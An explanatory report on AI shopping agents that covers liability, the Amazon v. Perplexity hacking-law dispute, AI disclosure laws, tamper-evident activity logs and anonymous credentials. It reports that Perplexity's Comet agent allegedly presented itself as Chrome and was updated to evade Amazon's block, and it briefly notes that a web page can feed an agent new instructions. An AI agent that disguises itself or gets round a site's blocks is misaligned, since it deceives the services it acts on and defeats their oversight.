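Existing law mostly attributes what software does to whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was easy because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its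 own website. Responsibility is harder to assign for a shopping agent, which works for a customer, runs on a developer's software and acts on somebody else's website.

Payment rules may also put more of the risk on users than they expect. US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised bank transfers, but the protection generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or password to. That exception was meant for relatives and employees. If courts extended it to software, customers who gave an agent their password could have to pay for its mistakes.

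### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

The first major court case about shopping agents concerned disclosure. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy goods for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) said that it had detected Perplexity's agent, Comet, in early August, that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity had refused to make it identify itself. Amazon blocked Comet and, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, alleges that Perplexity then released an update to evade the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

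Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In the complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon says Perplexity's agent "covertly poses as a human customer". Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Payments Dive.

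On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. Courthouse News reports that she also thought the order would do Perplexity limited harm, since people could still use Comet on other websites. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

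### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key with which Perplexity then entered Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, as Stockopedia reports. The panel ended up relying on the path the data took:

1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to that computer.
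2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser carries them out and sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers direct the shopping but never connect to Amazon's. The court took its clearest description of this from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supports Perplexity.

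On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant can't be the one who gains access because it is a tool. The court held that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

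Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers sent the Assistant its instructions. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that in that case the court had assumed access and focused on authorisation. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address, but the court didn't think the older cases fitted an AI agent perfectly either.

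The court was also reluctant to apply a criminal law broadly. US courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might have been guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise the use of a shopping assistant.

Under this reasoning, it is very important where the browser runs. Some agents use a remote browser on a company's servers, so the company's machine sends the requests to the shop. The court didn't rule on that arrangement. Two agents could buy the same shoes for the same customer, and a court might find that the customer entered the website in one case and the company did in the other.

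The decision concerned only the injunction, so Amazon can still try to prove its case. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like negligence), and whether different facts might show that the company controlled the Assistant closely enough to have entered Amazon's servers. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

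### From hacking law to contracts

Within two weeks, Amazon was relying on its contracts instead. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

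Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage but can't see them. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that websites usually turn away unwanted bots by naming them in a file called robots.txt, but Muse gave Amazon no name to list.

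On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than the judges understood, it may have the different facts that Smith allowed for.

Contract law could leave customers worse off. Amazon's notice cites terms that its customers accepted, so the person who sent the agent may be the one who broke them, and Amazon could close that person's account without suing anyone. The appeals court protected users from a strained reading of criminal law, but it also found that the user is the one who enters the website, which is easy to reconcile with holding the user to the website's terms.

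### What disclosure laws require

Several laws already require people or companies to disclose AI:

| Law | Who has to disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), since 2 August 2026 | The provider that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name | When a person deals directly with the system, unless it is obvious that it is AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), since 2 August 2026 | Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, except for private, non-professional purposes | When the result could pass as real |
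| California's bot law, since July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to interact with a person in California | When they would otherwise be hiding the bot in order to deceive someone into a sale or influence a vote |
| Utah's AI law, since May 2024 | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks |
| Maine's chatbot law, since 2025 | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human |
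| New York's companion law, since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start, and every three hours of continued use |
| California's companion law, since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human |

The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act did not cover the two duties in the table, though it did cover another duty in Article 50, marking AI-generated content. A company that breaches either of the two duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts much open-source software from other duties but not from these two.

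Most of these laws protect a person who encounters a company's AI system, but at an identity checkpoint the company usually encounters the customer's. An agent that fills in a web form interacts with a server, so Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply, even if a clerk reads the form later. If the agent phones the clerk, Article 50(1) does apply. It requires the agent's provider, not the customer who told it to call, to design the agent so that the clerk learns it is AI.

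Although California's bot law includes companies in its definition of a person, it doesn't seem to cover an agent that buys shoes with its owner's real name and money, because the agent isn't deceiving the shop into a sale. The Utah, Maine and companion laws bind businesses, so they don't require a customer's agent to disclose anything to a bank.

A deepfake at a selfie check comes closer to what Article 50(4) covers, at least when a professional fraudster is behind it. The duty to label deepfakes adds little there, since the fraudster is already breaking fraud law and would fail the check by labelling the picture as fake. In practice, a service that wants customers' agents to identify themselves has to require this in its own terms, as Amazon did.

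### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

If an agent poses as a human customer, the shop cannot limit the agent's speed, warn its owner about a known flaw or contact its operator when something goes wrong. Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants, and said they should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Customers also have an interest, because Comet sends Perplexity's servers screenshots that can show their order history and addresses.

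But a platform can easily exclude an agent that identifies itself, and may have commercial reasons to do so. Perplexity says Amazon is more interested in showing people ads and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon also has its own agents. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes a shopping chatbot called Rufus and a test of "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites. It also reports that Amazon restricted AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025.

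Amazon's evidence that Comet harmed its store was weak. Its witnesses said the Assistant might not find the best price or delivery option. Smith called this kind of harm abstract, because customers who chose the Assistant might not blame Amazon for the Assistant's mistakes. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Smith concluded that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

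Compulsory identification would also burden people who have nothing to do with shopping. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which introduces a brief filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would deter journalism and research in the public interest. A journalist who checks whether a shop charges different customers different prices can't announce the test first. A blind customer who relies on an agent to read and complete forms would have to disclose the agent to every website, including any that refuse agents.

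Much of the disagreement is about what a service may do with the information. "This is an agent" reveals less than "this is Perplexity's agent", and far less than "this is Lena's agent". A law could require an agent to identify itself as an agent whenever asked, but to name its company or user only for purchases and accounts, where the service has more at stake. It could also forbid large platforms from refusing agents merely because they compete with the platforms' own. Regulators would find that rule hard to enforce, since a platform can often present a commercial objection as a concern about security or customer service. But without it, compulsory identification would give the largest platforms an easy way to keep rival agents out.

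Such a law would do no more than voluntary signatures to stop a fraudster's agent from posing as a person.

### Records that lead back to a person

Identifying an agent at a checkpoint is of limited use if nobody can later find out what happened. Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). *IDs for AI Systems*, which Chan wrote with other colleagues the same year, suggests giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A model may serve millions of people, and the web address in an agent's signature identifies only a company, whereas an instance identifier can narrow the search to one customer's session.

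If someone disputed the $900 payment, an investigator would need several records, usually from different organisations:

| Record | Who is likely to keep it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The order and the signed request | The shop | The time, the goods and the operator's address |
| The instance identifier | The shop and the operator | The session that placed the order |
| The activity log | The operator | The customer's account, their instructions, the pages the agent read and what it did |
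| The delegation | The shop and the operator | What the customer had permitted |
| The enrolment record | The identity provider | The customer's name |

One missing record can prevent an investigator from tracing an agent's action to a person. For example, if the operator deletes its logs after 30 days and Lena notices the payment after 60, the investigator may learn which company ran the agent but not whose instructions it followed.

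The activity log matters most for deciding who was at fault. It can show whether Lena asked for the purchase, the agent misunderstood her, or a web page gave it new instructions. It is also in the hands of the operator, which may be to blame and therefore has a reason to alter it. A standard safeguard is to chain the entries together with a hash function *H*:

*h*₁ = *H*(entry 1), *h*₂ = *H*(entry 2, *h*₁), *h*₃ = *H*(entry 3, *h*₂), …

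In a hash chain, changing one entry changes every later hash. If the operator gives an outside party the latest hash each day, it can't rewrite older entries unnoticed, and the outside party never sees the entries' contents. The chain doesn't help if the operator never recorded something.

Even complete records may not show who was using the account or key, as the defendant argued in the ABN AMRO case. The bank might still need separate evidence that Lena herself approved the payment, such as a confirmation from another device.

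Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. An agent that books medical appointments, answers letters and does the shopping leaves its operator with an unusually full account of the user's life, which a thief, a divorce lawyer or a government might want. The operator can reduce the risk by deleting page contents and conversations after a few months and keeping only the times, permissions and hashes. An investigator would then know that the agent made a purchase but might not be able to find out why.

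### Anonymous credentials and conditional unmasking

A personhood credential is designed to remove the last step in this trail, from an account to a name. This protects Lena if she criticises her employer on the forum. It also protects a member who sends an agent to harass her, because the forum can ban that member's pseudonym but can't tell the police who it belongs to.

Cryptographers have long looked for a middle way. In 1991, David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described group signatures, which let any member of a group sign anonymously while a designated authority can still identify the signer. A credential could use the same idea:

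1. When Lena joins the forum, her phone encrypts her identity with the public key of an independent authority.
2. The phone gives the forum the encrypted identity, with a zero-knowledge proof that it belongs to the holder of the credential.
3. The forum stores it but can't read it.
4. If a court orders disclosure, the authority decrypts that one record.

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can unmask every user whose encrypted identity they can obtain, including from old records. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the chance that the key is stolen within ten years is 18%. Splitting the key among five organisations, so that any three can decrypt a record together, lowers this to about 4.6% if each share is as likely to be stolen as the whole key and the thefts are independent. If the organisations also replace their shares every year, so that old stolen shares become useless, the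 figure falls below 0.1%. But if all five organisations are in one country, its government could pass a law that compels them all to cooperate.

Breaking the encryption would have the same effect as stealing the key. A forum that keeps encrypted identities for 20 years relies on nobody finding a practical attack in that time. The blind signatures used for some personhood credentials don't carry this risk.

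The rules for unmasking can also change after people have joined. A government might introduce the system to investigate fraud and terrorism, then extend it to defamation, copyright infringement and insults to officials. Users can't withdraw the encrypted identities they have already handed over. A public count of disclosures, a judge's approval for each one and a duty to notify the person afterwards would make abuse easier to detect, but these safeguards would do little to protect people in a country where judges follow the government's orders.

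For some offences, no authority is necessary. In 1988, Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed digital cash that identifies its owner only if the owner spends the same coin twice. A simplified version for a one-time token uses a straight line. Suppose Lena's identity is the number 7 and her phone picks a secret slope of 4 for the token:

- At the first use, the service sends the number 2, and the phone answers 7 + 4 × 2 = 15.
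- One point lies on many possible lines, so this answer doesn't reveal the 7.
- At a second use of the same token, the service sends 5, and the phone answers 7 + 4 × 5 = 27.
- The two points give the slope, (27 − 15) / (5 − 2) = 4, and then the identity, 15 − 4 × 2 = 7.

Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders and require a proof that each answer is correct. Nobody can unmask a user who follows the rule, and no official has to decide who broke it. The method works only for rules that a computer can check exactly, such as "use this token once", so it can't detect harassment or a shop that never delivers.

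Any method of unmasking reveals the person who enrolled, and professional offenders can hire someone else to enrol. If an organiser like those at Idena sent out 50 agents on 50 rented credentials, the authority would identify 50 people who had each earned a few dollars. The organiser might not appear in any of the records, while people who had rented out a credential without understanding the consequences might face the police.

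A service could ask for a deposit instead of a name when the likely harm is small and financial. A marketplace might hold $50 from each pseudonymous seller and use it to refund customers who receive nothing, without identifying the seller. But a deposit large enough to cover a $900 loss would keep many honest sellers out.
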